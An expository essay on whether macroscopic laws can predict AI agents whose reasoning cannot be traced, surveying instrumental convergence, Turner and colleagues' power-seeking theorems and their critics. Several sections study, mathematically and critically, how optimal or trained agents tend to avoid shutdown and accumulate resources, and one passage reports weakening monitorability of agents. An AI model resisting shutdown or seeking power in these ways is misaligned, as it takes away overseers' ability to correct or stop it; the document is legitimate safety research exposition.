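# Macroscopic laws for AI agents whose reasoning cannot be traced

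## What a law must do when an agent's reasoning cannot be followed

A macroscopic law predicts how a system will behave from a few quantities that an observer can measure without tracking the system's parts. For example, a litre of room air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can track their paths. The ideal gas law, pV = NkT, still gives the pressure p on the walls from the number of molecules N, the volume V they fill, their temperature T and a constant of nature k. Some researchers now look for such laws for advanced AI agents, whose internal reasoning is too large or too hidden for anyone to follow. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, for instance, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) seek a macroscopic description that does not depend on the details of the model inside the agent.

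The gas law works partly because a gas contains so many molecules. Pressure is the sum of a vast number of small, nearly independent impacts, and the relative fluctuation of such a sum shrinks as 1/√N. For a litre of air, it is less than one part in a hundred billion. The law also depends on energy being conserved. Molecules exchange energy when they collide, but the total in a sealed, insulated container stays the same, so a measurement of it today still describes the gas tomorrow. Collisions scramble nearly everything else, so the gas soon loses almost all trace of how it started. Almost every arrangement of molecules with the same energy and volume exerts the same pressure.

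Physicists call this kind of summary coarse-graining. They replace a detailed description with a few quantities, which works only when the omitted details don't affect the answer to the question being asked. For example, the temperature and volume of a gas are enough to predict its pressure, but not where a particular molecule will be in a minute.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, usually repeatedly. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each situation it could face. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that agency comes in degrees: a thermostat acts to reach a set temperature, while a chess engine plans many moves ahead to reach checkmate.

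Developers build most current AI agents around a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. A surrounding program passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or code editor and feeds the results back in. Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, a reward function gives a number to each state or outcome it reaches, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

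A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but it describes preferences. An agent acts as if it had the utility function U when it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of U over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under that action. An observer infers a utility function from the agent's choices, whereas developers choose a reward function before training. Training an agent on a reward function does not guarantee that its choices fit any utility function, or that such a function would match the reward function.

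Engineers can often understand how a trained model reaches its answers only by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing any. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

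The argument from large numbers that works for a gas applies only partly to such a system. A language model contains billions of interacting quantities, but training has tuned them to work together, so they don't behave like independent molecules. The people who rely on an agent also tend to care about single decisions, such as whether it deletes a database, rather than averages. Averages become useful again when there are many agents. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities of language-model agents and forecast how their opinions would shift, using equations that physicists first used for magnets.

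Nobody has found a quantity that an agent's reasoning conserves in the way collisions conserve energy. Budgets of money, electricity and computing time limit how much an agent can do, but knowing them isn't enough to predict what it will do. Small details may not average out either, because one sentence in a web page or one early mistake can change the course of a long task. *Is AI Physical?* (Greenspan, 2025) gives this sensitivity to starting conditions as a reason nobody can list all the ways an agent might interact with the world.

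Coarse-graining may still be possible where the reasons behind the gas law fail, and this can be tested. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) take a language model's internal activations as the microstate x and look for a much smaller summary, the macrostate z. They require z to drop irrelevant detail, to help people explain, predict and control the model better than rival summaries do, and to have nearly closed dynamics. Dynamics are closed when, once an observer knows the present summary, the full detail adds almost nothing to a forecast of the next one. In symbols, I(z′; z, x) ≈ I(z′; z), where z′ is the next summary and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

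Ustaomeroglu and Qu's summary consists of 128 numbers, which an encoder computes from one middle layer of the network. From these numbers they could predict, early in a response, whether a model would become sycophantic, meaning that it would flatter the user by agreeing. Their method requires access to the model's internals, so it falls outside the class of laws at issue here. The closure test, however, also applies to summaries that an observer takes from outside, such as an agent's past success rate or the resources available to it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu argue that such summaries are useful even when access is complete, because a full list of weights and activations does not show how the computation is organised at the level that governs behaviour.

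### Predicting the result without the moves

Unlike the behavior of a gas, a single agent's actions depend on where they lead. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a chess example to show how this affects prediction. Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, before a spectator who is far weaker than both. The spectator can only predict the best move he sees, so he makes the same guess for either player. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only the probability he gives to the whole class of final positions in which Kasparov has won. That class is vague and enormous, but the forecast is still testable because a vast number of other positions would refute it.

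In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns. He needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads, but not where the trip begins.

An older, more pessimistic version of this idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. When he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) generalises the difficulty to writers who tried to extrapolate technology and felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge expected that people would have to discard their models when greater-than-human intelligence arrived.

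*Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, argues that a weaker chess player cannot predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict them all could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Yet the more powerful the program is, the surer the weaker player can be of losing.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows how a player can be unsure of Deep Blue's next move and still expect it to win. Suppose the player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but his forecast of the final result is very different. If Deep Blue plays a move he thought unlikely, he should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue must have rated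 that move above all the others. If RandomBlue plays it, he should expect to win sooner. His forecasts of the result differ only because he lacks the computing power to trace the consequences of every position.

This is a different kind of predictability from that of the gas. In the comments under *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objected that a pinball also ends up in a predictable place by an unpredictable route. Others replied that the odds at each bounce determine the odds of the pinball's final position, which is not true of Kasparov's moves. Another contrasted this with entropy, saying that someone who is 99.9999% sure of an outcome class containing 99.9999% of all states knows nothing. A better comparison, also from the comments, is a thermostat set to 20°C. The room's temperature is easy to forecast, but the times when the heating switches on are hard to forecast because they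 depend on the weather and how many people are in the room. An observer can predict the temperature without tracking these disturbances because feedback cancels them.

Surprising moves alone are not evidence of strength. A reader of Yudkowsky's companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, noticed that a random player's moves are as hard to predict as a strong player's, and that the result, a loss, is just as easy to predict. The observer therefore needs independent evidence of competence. Arbital adds that the reasoning fails in very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where a child can learn perfect play and no opponent can be unpredictably better. One objection is that a patient person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by running its calculations by hand. This is true, and developers do something similar when they run a copy of an agent in a test environment. But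 this method repeats the whole computation, and it forecasts only the situations that someone thought to run.

Even careful inferences from outcomes can fail. In March 2016, while the Go program AlphaGo was beating the champion Lee Sedol, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) drew lessons from games that looked even to human experts but that AlphaGo still won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the piece. AlphaGo's goal was never in doubt, but the assumption that its skill was reliably superhuman was weak because it rested on two or three games.

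### Theorems, limits and fitted curves

Candidate laws for AI agents come in three kinds, one of which is theorems about optimal behaviour. A mathematician specifies an environment and a range of goals, then derives what an optimal agent would do. The power-seeking theorems, for example, give conditions under which keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Even a correctly proven theorem may not apply to real agents, which may be far from optimal and may have goals very different from those typical of the range.

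Limits on what an agent can do require no assumption about its goals. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview by the science journalist Horgan, Yudkowsky described Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, as "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". He insisted that it is a law rather than advice on how to think. Any system that arrives at a well-calibrated 99% confidence must have combined good enough starting assumptions with strong enough evidence, whatever went on inside it. Such a limit can be entirely secure and still leave open nearly everything an agent might do.

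Researchers find fitted regularities by measuring how some quantity changes across many systems and finding a formula that matches, as with the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Greenspan places AI research as a whole in this empirical phase, without a theoretical framework for deriving such formulas from first principles. A formula can fit the data well and still mislead about the underlying mechanism. Greenspan's example is Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted the planets' motions as well as Kepler's laws did, though only Kepler's account survived Newton's theory of gravity. It is also unclear which scaling laws are universal, meaning that they hold across different kinds of systems, and Greenspan warns that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simple models.

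### Four questions for any candidate

Chess ratings are a useful standard of comparison because they are a working macroscopic law for intelligent players. Under the Elo formula, a player rated R₁ should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) per game against one rated R₂, with a draw counting as half a point. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91.

The law's inputs should be measurable from outside the agent. Ratings come from past results, so nobody has to examine a player's thinking. An agent's goal is much harder to measure. Levine recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which is to predict a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and considers it increasingly useful for AI agents. Someone still has to work out which beliefs and goals to ascribe.

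A law must forbid some behaviour. For any sequence of actions, there is a reward function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. "The agent will do whatever best serves its goals" is therefore compatible with every possible record unless someone fixes the goals in advance. The Elo formula, by contrast, would be wrong if players with a 400-point lead kept averaging 0.6 points per game.

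A law must state its scope conditions, the assumptions that must hold for it to apply. The ideal gas law fails when molecules crowd together or begin to condense. The chess forecast assumes that both players want to win and that neither gets outside help. For AI agents, these conditions deserve the most scrutiny, because a law can be proved correctly or fit its data perfectly and still not apply to the agent in question.

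A law must predict results before they happen, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers will match any past record. Arbital describes a procedure for making such predictions. It finds a compact description of what an agent's past actions brought about, treats that description as the agent's goal, and forecasts similar results in new situations. Only the forecasts test the description, since it was chosen to fit the past actions.

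One objection to the whole search is that physical laws govern single particles or enormous numbers of them, and constrain agents only at the extremes. No agent can expand faster than light or escape thermodynamics, for example. Agents work at scales in between, where circumstances change quickly and these limits rule out almost nothing that anyone would have expected. This is a strong objection to laws that limit what is possible, except when an agent runs close to the limit. It is weaker against the other kinds of law, because thermostats and chess ratings both work at intermediate scales and describing them requires no particle physics.

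Both, however, depend on knowledge that is missing for a new AI agent. A thermostat's dial shows its goal, and chess players share a known aim and leave long records of play under fixed rules. Developers release an agent without being able to read its goal directly, and it soon meets situations that no record covers. A law for such an agent must either work without the goal or use something measurable in its place.

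## How the shape of an environment can favour keeping options open

One way to study an agent without knowing its goal is to look at the means it may need. Agents with very different goals may need some of the same things, such as money, electricity or staying switched on. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) made the case for self-protection with the example of a chess robot. The robot plays no chess while it is off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death.

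The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that attaining certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He presents the thesis as a way to predict an agent's behaviour when nobody knows what its designers built into it or which motives it inherited. It lets us predict what the agent will try to secure but not the particular steps, just as we can predict that a strong chess player will win without predicting the moves. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can have good reason to do something without feeling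 an urge to do it, as when people file tax returns.

Whether a resource is worth pursuing depends on the agent's situation as well as its goal. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that one without the technology to exploit raw materials may gain little from collecting them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims, that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Mathematical models partly connect the two claims by using a single function to represent everything the agent cares about, including any scruples,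 and finding the action that is best overall.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model of this kind, which divides a universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources among the regions, and the allocation determines which actions it can take in each. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. Suppose it is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where people live. If extraction there returns at least the resources it uses, and the extracted resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts something from that region. This also holds if the agent has a mild preference about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

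Their example is a universe of bits in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, permanently destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. If the other regions contain enough 0s to convert, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it still leaves at most one 0, burning the others or turning them into 1s.

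Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent plans perfectly and is not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's survival only crudely. The model also assumes that the agent's goal gives little or no weight to some region, and it can't be used to work out how many goals are like that.

### Counting goals in a very small world

In a toy example, an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle permanently in one of two places, A or B. Only the reward of its final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states (shutdown, A and B).

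| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |

Shutdown is best in two cases and the room in four. The room is best more often only because it has two of the three places where the highest reward can be. With k places in the room, shutdown is best in one of every k + 1 assignments, which is 10% for nine places and 1% for 99. The sizes of the rewards make no difference as long as they are all different, so changing the 3 to 3,000 would leave the last column the same.

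A swapping argument gives a weaker result but works in much more complicated worlds. In any assignment where shutdown is best, swapping shutdown's reward with A's gives A the highest reward, which makes the room the best choice. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so each assignment that favours shutdown has its own matching assignment that favours the room. The room is therefore the best choice at least as often as shutdown.

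### Visit distributions and POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds a general theory on this kind of exchange. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the chosen action. Turner and colleagues remove the reward function and study the rest, which determines where the agent can go.

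In the main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits, none of which lets it return. One exit leads to shutdown, a terminal state that the agent cannot leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but whenever it visits L2, it must go back to L1 on the next step. The third exit leads to a room on the right with states R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either state or move between them.

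Any policy produces a sequence of states. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much delay reduces the weight of a reward, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. Adding up the discounted visits to each state gives the policy's visit distribution:

f = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for state s and 0 elsewhere. If chance affects the agent's path, f uses the average number of visits. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state times that state's reward.

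At γ = 0.9, an agent that has shut down has one possible visit distribution, with 10 discounted visits to shutdown. From L1 it has two, because it can stay and make 10 visits to L1, or alternate and make about 5.3 to L1 and 4.7 to L2. From R1 it has three, because it can stay, alternate, or move to R2 and remain there. These distributions are the agent's options in the formal sense. Some of them can never be the single best plan, whatever the reward function. For example, settling in the better of R1 and R2 is always at least as good as alternating between them.

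POWER measures how well an agent in state s could do on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s by acting optimally for the reward function R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the remaining total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

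Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At R1, it can get the larger of two draws on every future step, so its POWER is 2/3. L1 falls between them because the agent can get the larger of two draws only on every other step, starting with the first. On the steps in between, it returns to L1 and gets L1's reward, so its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ). At γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.50 after shutdown, about 0.59 at L1 and about 0.67 at R1.

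### A vote within each orbit

These values depend on the chosen distribution. If only shutdown earned a reward, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that R1 offers more than shutdown without relying on one particular distribution.

They found it by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions made from it by swapping which states receive which rewards. Apart from the starting state, whose reward doesn't affect the choice, the six rows of the table above form an orbit. Turner and colleagues imagine the members of an orbit voting on which of two states gives more POWER. The first state is at least as powerful "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, the votes for it equal or outnumber the votes against it:

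number of R′ in the orbit with POWER(s₁) > POWER(s₂) ≥ number with POWER(s₁) < POWER(s₂)

Members that rank the two states equally don't count for either side. The same definition works for a distribution over reward functions, whose orbit consists of its rearranged versions. It also works for comparing actions by how often each is optimal.

The exchange argument decides the vote between L1 and R1. Swap L1's reward with R1's and L2's with R2's. For everything the agent can do from L1, it can do the matching thing from R1, so the right room contains a copy of the left. Now suppose that some reward function R makes L1 the better place to be. Write V for the best value achievable under R, and V′ for the best value after the swap. Then:

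V′(R1) ≥ V(L1) > V(R1) ≥ V′(L1)

The first inequality holds because an agent at R1 can now imitate whatever it would have done at L1. The last inequality holds because anything an agent can do at L1 after the swap had a counterpart at R1 before it. Every vote for L1 therefore has a matching vote for R1, so R1 gets at least as many votes as L1 in every orbit. In some orbits it gets more, because settling in R2 has no counterpart on the left.

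Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for actions. At any discount rate, entering the right room is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as entering the left one. This result requires that the agent cannot get into either room by another route.

Most reward functions rank left above shutdown, and most rank right above left, but the two majorities need not contain the same reward functions. It therefore does not follow that most reward functions rank right first, left second and shutdown last.

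### Shutdown in the long run

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the exact matching these results need is hard to find outside toy worlds. It is easier to find when the agent maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). The agent's options then reduce to the patterns it can settle into, and the route it takes to reach them doesn't matter. The example has six such patterns: staying in shutdown, L1, R1 or R2, or alternating within either room. Alternating in the right room is never the single best plan.

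Their main theorem compares two sets of such patterns, D and D′. Suppose swapping certain states turns D′ into part of D, and no other pattern worth choosing shares a state with either set. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make it optimal to end up in D as in D′.

A corollary applies this to shutdown. If an agent can reach at least two states where it could remain forever, then for each one, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through such a state, as a robot may cross the centre of a room many times without idling there. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so it can only end up elsewhere by never entering it. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

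In the example, if rewards are independent and uniform, direct calculation shows that shutdown is best for about 24% of reward functions, the left room for 29% and the right room for 47%. The tendency is modest because each room adds little choice.

Turner and colleagues keep the rules of Pac-Man but discard its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any state of the screen. In the position they show, going left runs the player into a ghost and ends the game at once, while other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

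The theorem covers only agents that maximise long-run average reward. POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that gains POWER in the limit also gains it for a sufficiently patient agent. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the counts of optimal actions also carry over to such agents. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems contain no separate notion of a resource, and other agents appear only as part of the environment.

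### When more options do not settle the choice

The theorems allow outcomes to be random, but the probabilities must match exactly. Suppose one action leads to a 50:50 lottery between two states, and another lets the agent choose between two further 50:50 lotteries over different states. An exchange of states can map the first lottery onto one of the others, so the theorem applies. If the further lotteries were 51:49, no exchange would work, even though the agent's situation would hardly have changed. Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of options as a problem for future work.

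If one of the ghosts in the paper's Pac-Man example moved at random throughout the game, a living player could no longer be certain of reaching any particular final screen. Immediate death would still lead to a single screen with certainty, so it would have no exact counterpart among the player's other options. The corollary would then not establish that staying alive is best for most reward functions, though it might still be.

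Randomness can also remove the tendency itself. In the small world with places A and B, suppose a fair coin decides where the agent settles after it enters the room. Two of the three final states have a reward of 1, and the third has a reward of 0. Shutdown is strictly better in two of the three ways to assign these rewards, because it gives a certain 1 while the room gives 1/2 on average. The room still contains twice as many final states as shutdown, but the agent cannot choose between them.

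Moves that the agent can undo cause a different problem, because a patient agent gains almost no POWER from them. If the agent can step back and forth between two states, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, which is 0.01 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The results about single actions also fail in many of these cases, because stepping back gives the agent another route to the same states. The long-run theorem can still describe where the agent ends up, but not its first move.

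A corridor of four rooms shows why the difference matters. An agent starts in the first room and can stay in any room or move on to the next, but each door locks behind it. If its goal is to maximise average reward, it should settle in the room with the highest reward, which means leaving the first room in three of every four reward assignments. Leaving lowers its POWER from 0.80 to 0.75 under uniform rewards, because it can never return to that room. Most reward functions therefore lead the agent to give up an option at the first step, even though most also keep it out of the last room, as the corollary implies.

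In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner corrected a related misreading of an earlier version of the theory, that the choice giving an agent more POWER is always more likely to be optimal. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out the problem. In the post's example, a student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Trade school gives the student more POWER because they can still go to college afterwards, which keeps all three careers available. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the student should go straight to college two times out of three, because trade school would only delay a career that requires college.

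The published paper gives a formal example in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for fewer reward functions. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, which is the average maximum of three uniform draws between 0 and 1. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, the average maximum of two such draws. Yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the second for two thirds. An agent optimising a particular goal has no reason to give up reward for options it will never use in pursuing that goal.

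The two measures agree at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set then tends both to gain POWER and to be optimal. Shutdown usually creates such a fork, because an agent that has shut down can't reach anything still available to a running agent.

POWER also measures what the agent could achieve with an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. They therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. Under this variant, a state with fewer options can give the agent more power than a state whose extra options it has no realistic chance of finding. The theorems concern optimal agents and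 do not show whether trained agents are close enough to optimal for the results to apply.

Some of these difficulties don't depend on Markov decision processes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead and lets the agent assign any utilities to the final outcomes. If one branch offers every lottery over outcomes that a second offers and at least one more, an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose the first. If the first branch extends the second's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that branch.

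Tarsney concedes that real choices are seldom like this, because most actions close off something. He therefore also considers cases where one branch contains a rearranged copy of the other's options. In general, he shows only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger branch. In his counterexample, one branch leads to a single lottery, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second should take the single lottery, and an agent with the opposite preference should take the last one. Each preference is equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to choose either branch, despite the extra option in the larger one.

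All these counts also depend on what the modeller treats as a separate state. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. In the small world, if Dreamland had 98 states and the room had its two places, Dreamland would be best for 98% of assignments. Thorstad concludes that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could prevent the danger by offering it. If agents would treat it much like ordinary shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

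Shutdown and Dreamland differ in more than their labels. An agent makes no further choices after shutdown, whereas in Dreamland it can still choose which sheep to count. The theorem correctly implies that this freedom is valuable to an agent whose rewards vary from one sheep to the next. But few goals that anyone would give an agent reward different sheep differently, and rearranging the rewards of a sensible goal produces a great many that do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem in a footnote. Their vote gives every member of an orbit the same weight, even though people may be much more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

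## From most possible goals to the goals of a trained agent

The power-seeking theorems describe what is optimal for most reward functions, but a developer wants to know whether one particular trained agent will resist shutdown. That agent probably isn't optimal, and its goals, if it has any, come from training, not a random draw. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Several researchers have since tried, usually by relaxing one assumption and keeping the rest.

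### Agents that settle for good enough

Optimality was the easiest assumption to remove. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) treats an agent, or the process that trains it, as a rule with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or a training reward. For each setting, the rule gives the probability that the outcome falls in a set A or in a set B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, each setting that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B, so in every orbit (all the rearrangements of one setting), the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one.

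Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man, who can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. This gives six settings, and death has each value in two of them. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives under each of four decision rules.

| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
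|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pick at random, with odds that rise exponentially with value | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.67 |

An agent that follows the third rule is a satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough. It favours survival in two of the six settings and is indifferent in the other four. Lowering the standard doesn't remove the tendency to favour survival, because more of the outcomes that require survival become acceptable too.

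The last column is the same for every rule because averaging over all six settings treats the three outcomes alike. Each outcome gets a third of the probability, and two of them require Pac-Man to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided the larger set contains exact copies of the smaller one. This generality is also a limitation, because the prediction comes from averaging over settings and depends very little on how the agent makes decisions.

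The tendency also depends on what the settings control. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. If training attaches rewards to the first action alone, then for each setting that favours the ladder, at least four favour another action, so most settings get the player killed. If training rewards the screen the player eventually reaches, most settings favour the ladder, because death cuts the player off from nearly all later screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying, but also less useful.

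An agent's competence also affects how far a change in reward can redirect it. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of the game, so no change in the reward could send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to collect whichever items earn the most reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable. If so, the tendency to seek power should grow with skill.

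Retargetability is a property of the training process, though, and developers don't choose its settings at random. The theorem also requires the rearranged settings to be ones that developers might use. If developers penalised the player for every item it carried, the player would do best by carrying nothing and would have no reason to leave the first room. Rearranging the penalties among the items wouldn't change that.

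### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only training-compatible goals, meaning goals for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. They assume that the agent has learned a goal and model it as a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its actions in training were compatible with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

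Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where one action leads to certain shutdown. The new states never appeared in training, so swapping their rewards should leave a goal just as compatible with the training record. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward, r(off), only once. If it stays on, it can keep returning to some other new state with reward r(on). A patient agent counts those returns, after discounting, as V visits, where V is greater than 1. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, then:

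r(off) ≥ V × r(on)

No reward is negative in this model, so r(off) must be larger than r(on), unless both are zero. After the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth only r(on), while staying on is worth at least V × r(off), so the agent stays on. If there are n states it can keep returning to, there are n different swaps, so at least n training-compatible goals avoid shutdown for each one that favours it. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine such states.

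Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks this goal at random, with equal probability, from the compatible ones.
- States and actions are finite in number.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent is patient.
- The agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Whether an agent does better by shutting down depends partly on the sign of its rewards. If it loses one point in every state, it loses one point in total by shutting down, but a point at every step by staying on. Shutting down is better under all such goals, and swapping rewards between states doesn't change this.

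The argument also seems to require that the agent could not have reached the new states during training, a condition missing from the list. Otherwise, a patient agent with a large reward in one of those states would have gone there, and its goal would no longer fit the record. CoinRun meets this condition because the agent cannot walk from one level into another.

The equal-probability assumption is the hardest to accept, as CoinRun shows. If the agent's rewards for new states had been assigned at random, it could have gone anywhere in the altered levels, but it went to the end, as it always had. It had apparently learned to respond to a feature of the level, and that feature determined the value of places it had never seen. Krakovna and Kramar define goals in terms of such features before simplifying them to lists of rewards. A goal tied to features can still generalise badly, but its rewards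 cannot be swapped freely among new states.

### What rearranged goals reveal about an actual agent

Thorstad names the two claims in Bostrom's thesis. Goal realisation is the claim that some things would help with many goals, and goal pursuit is the claim that many agents will pursue those things. An argument for catastrophe needs a third claim, catastrophic goal pursuit, which is that many agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Many people pursue money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its competitors, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

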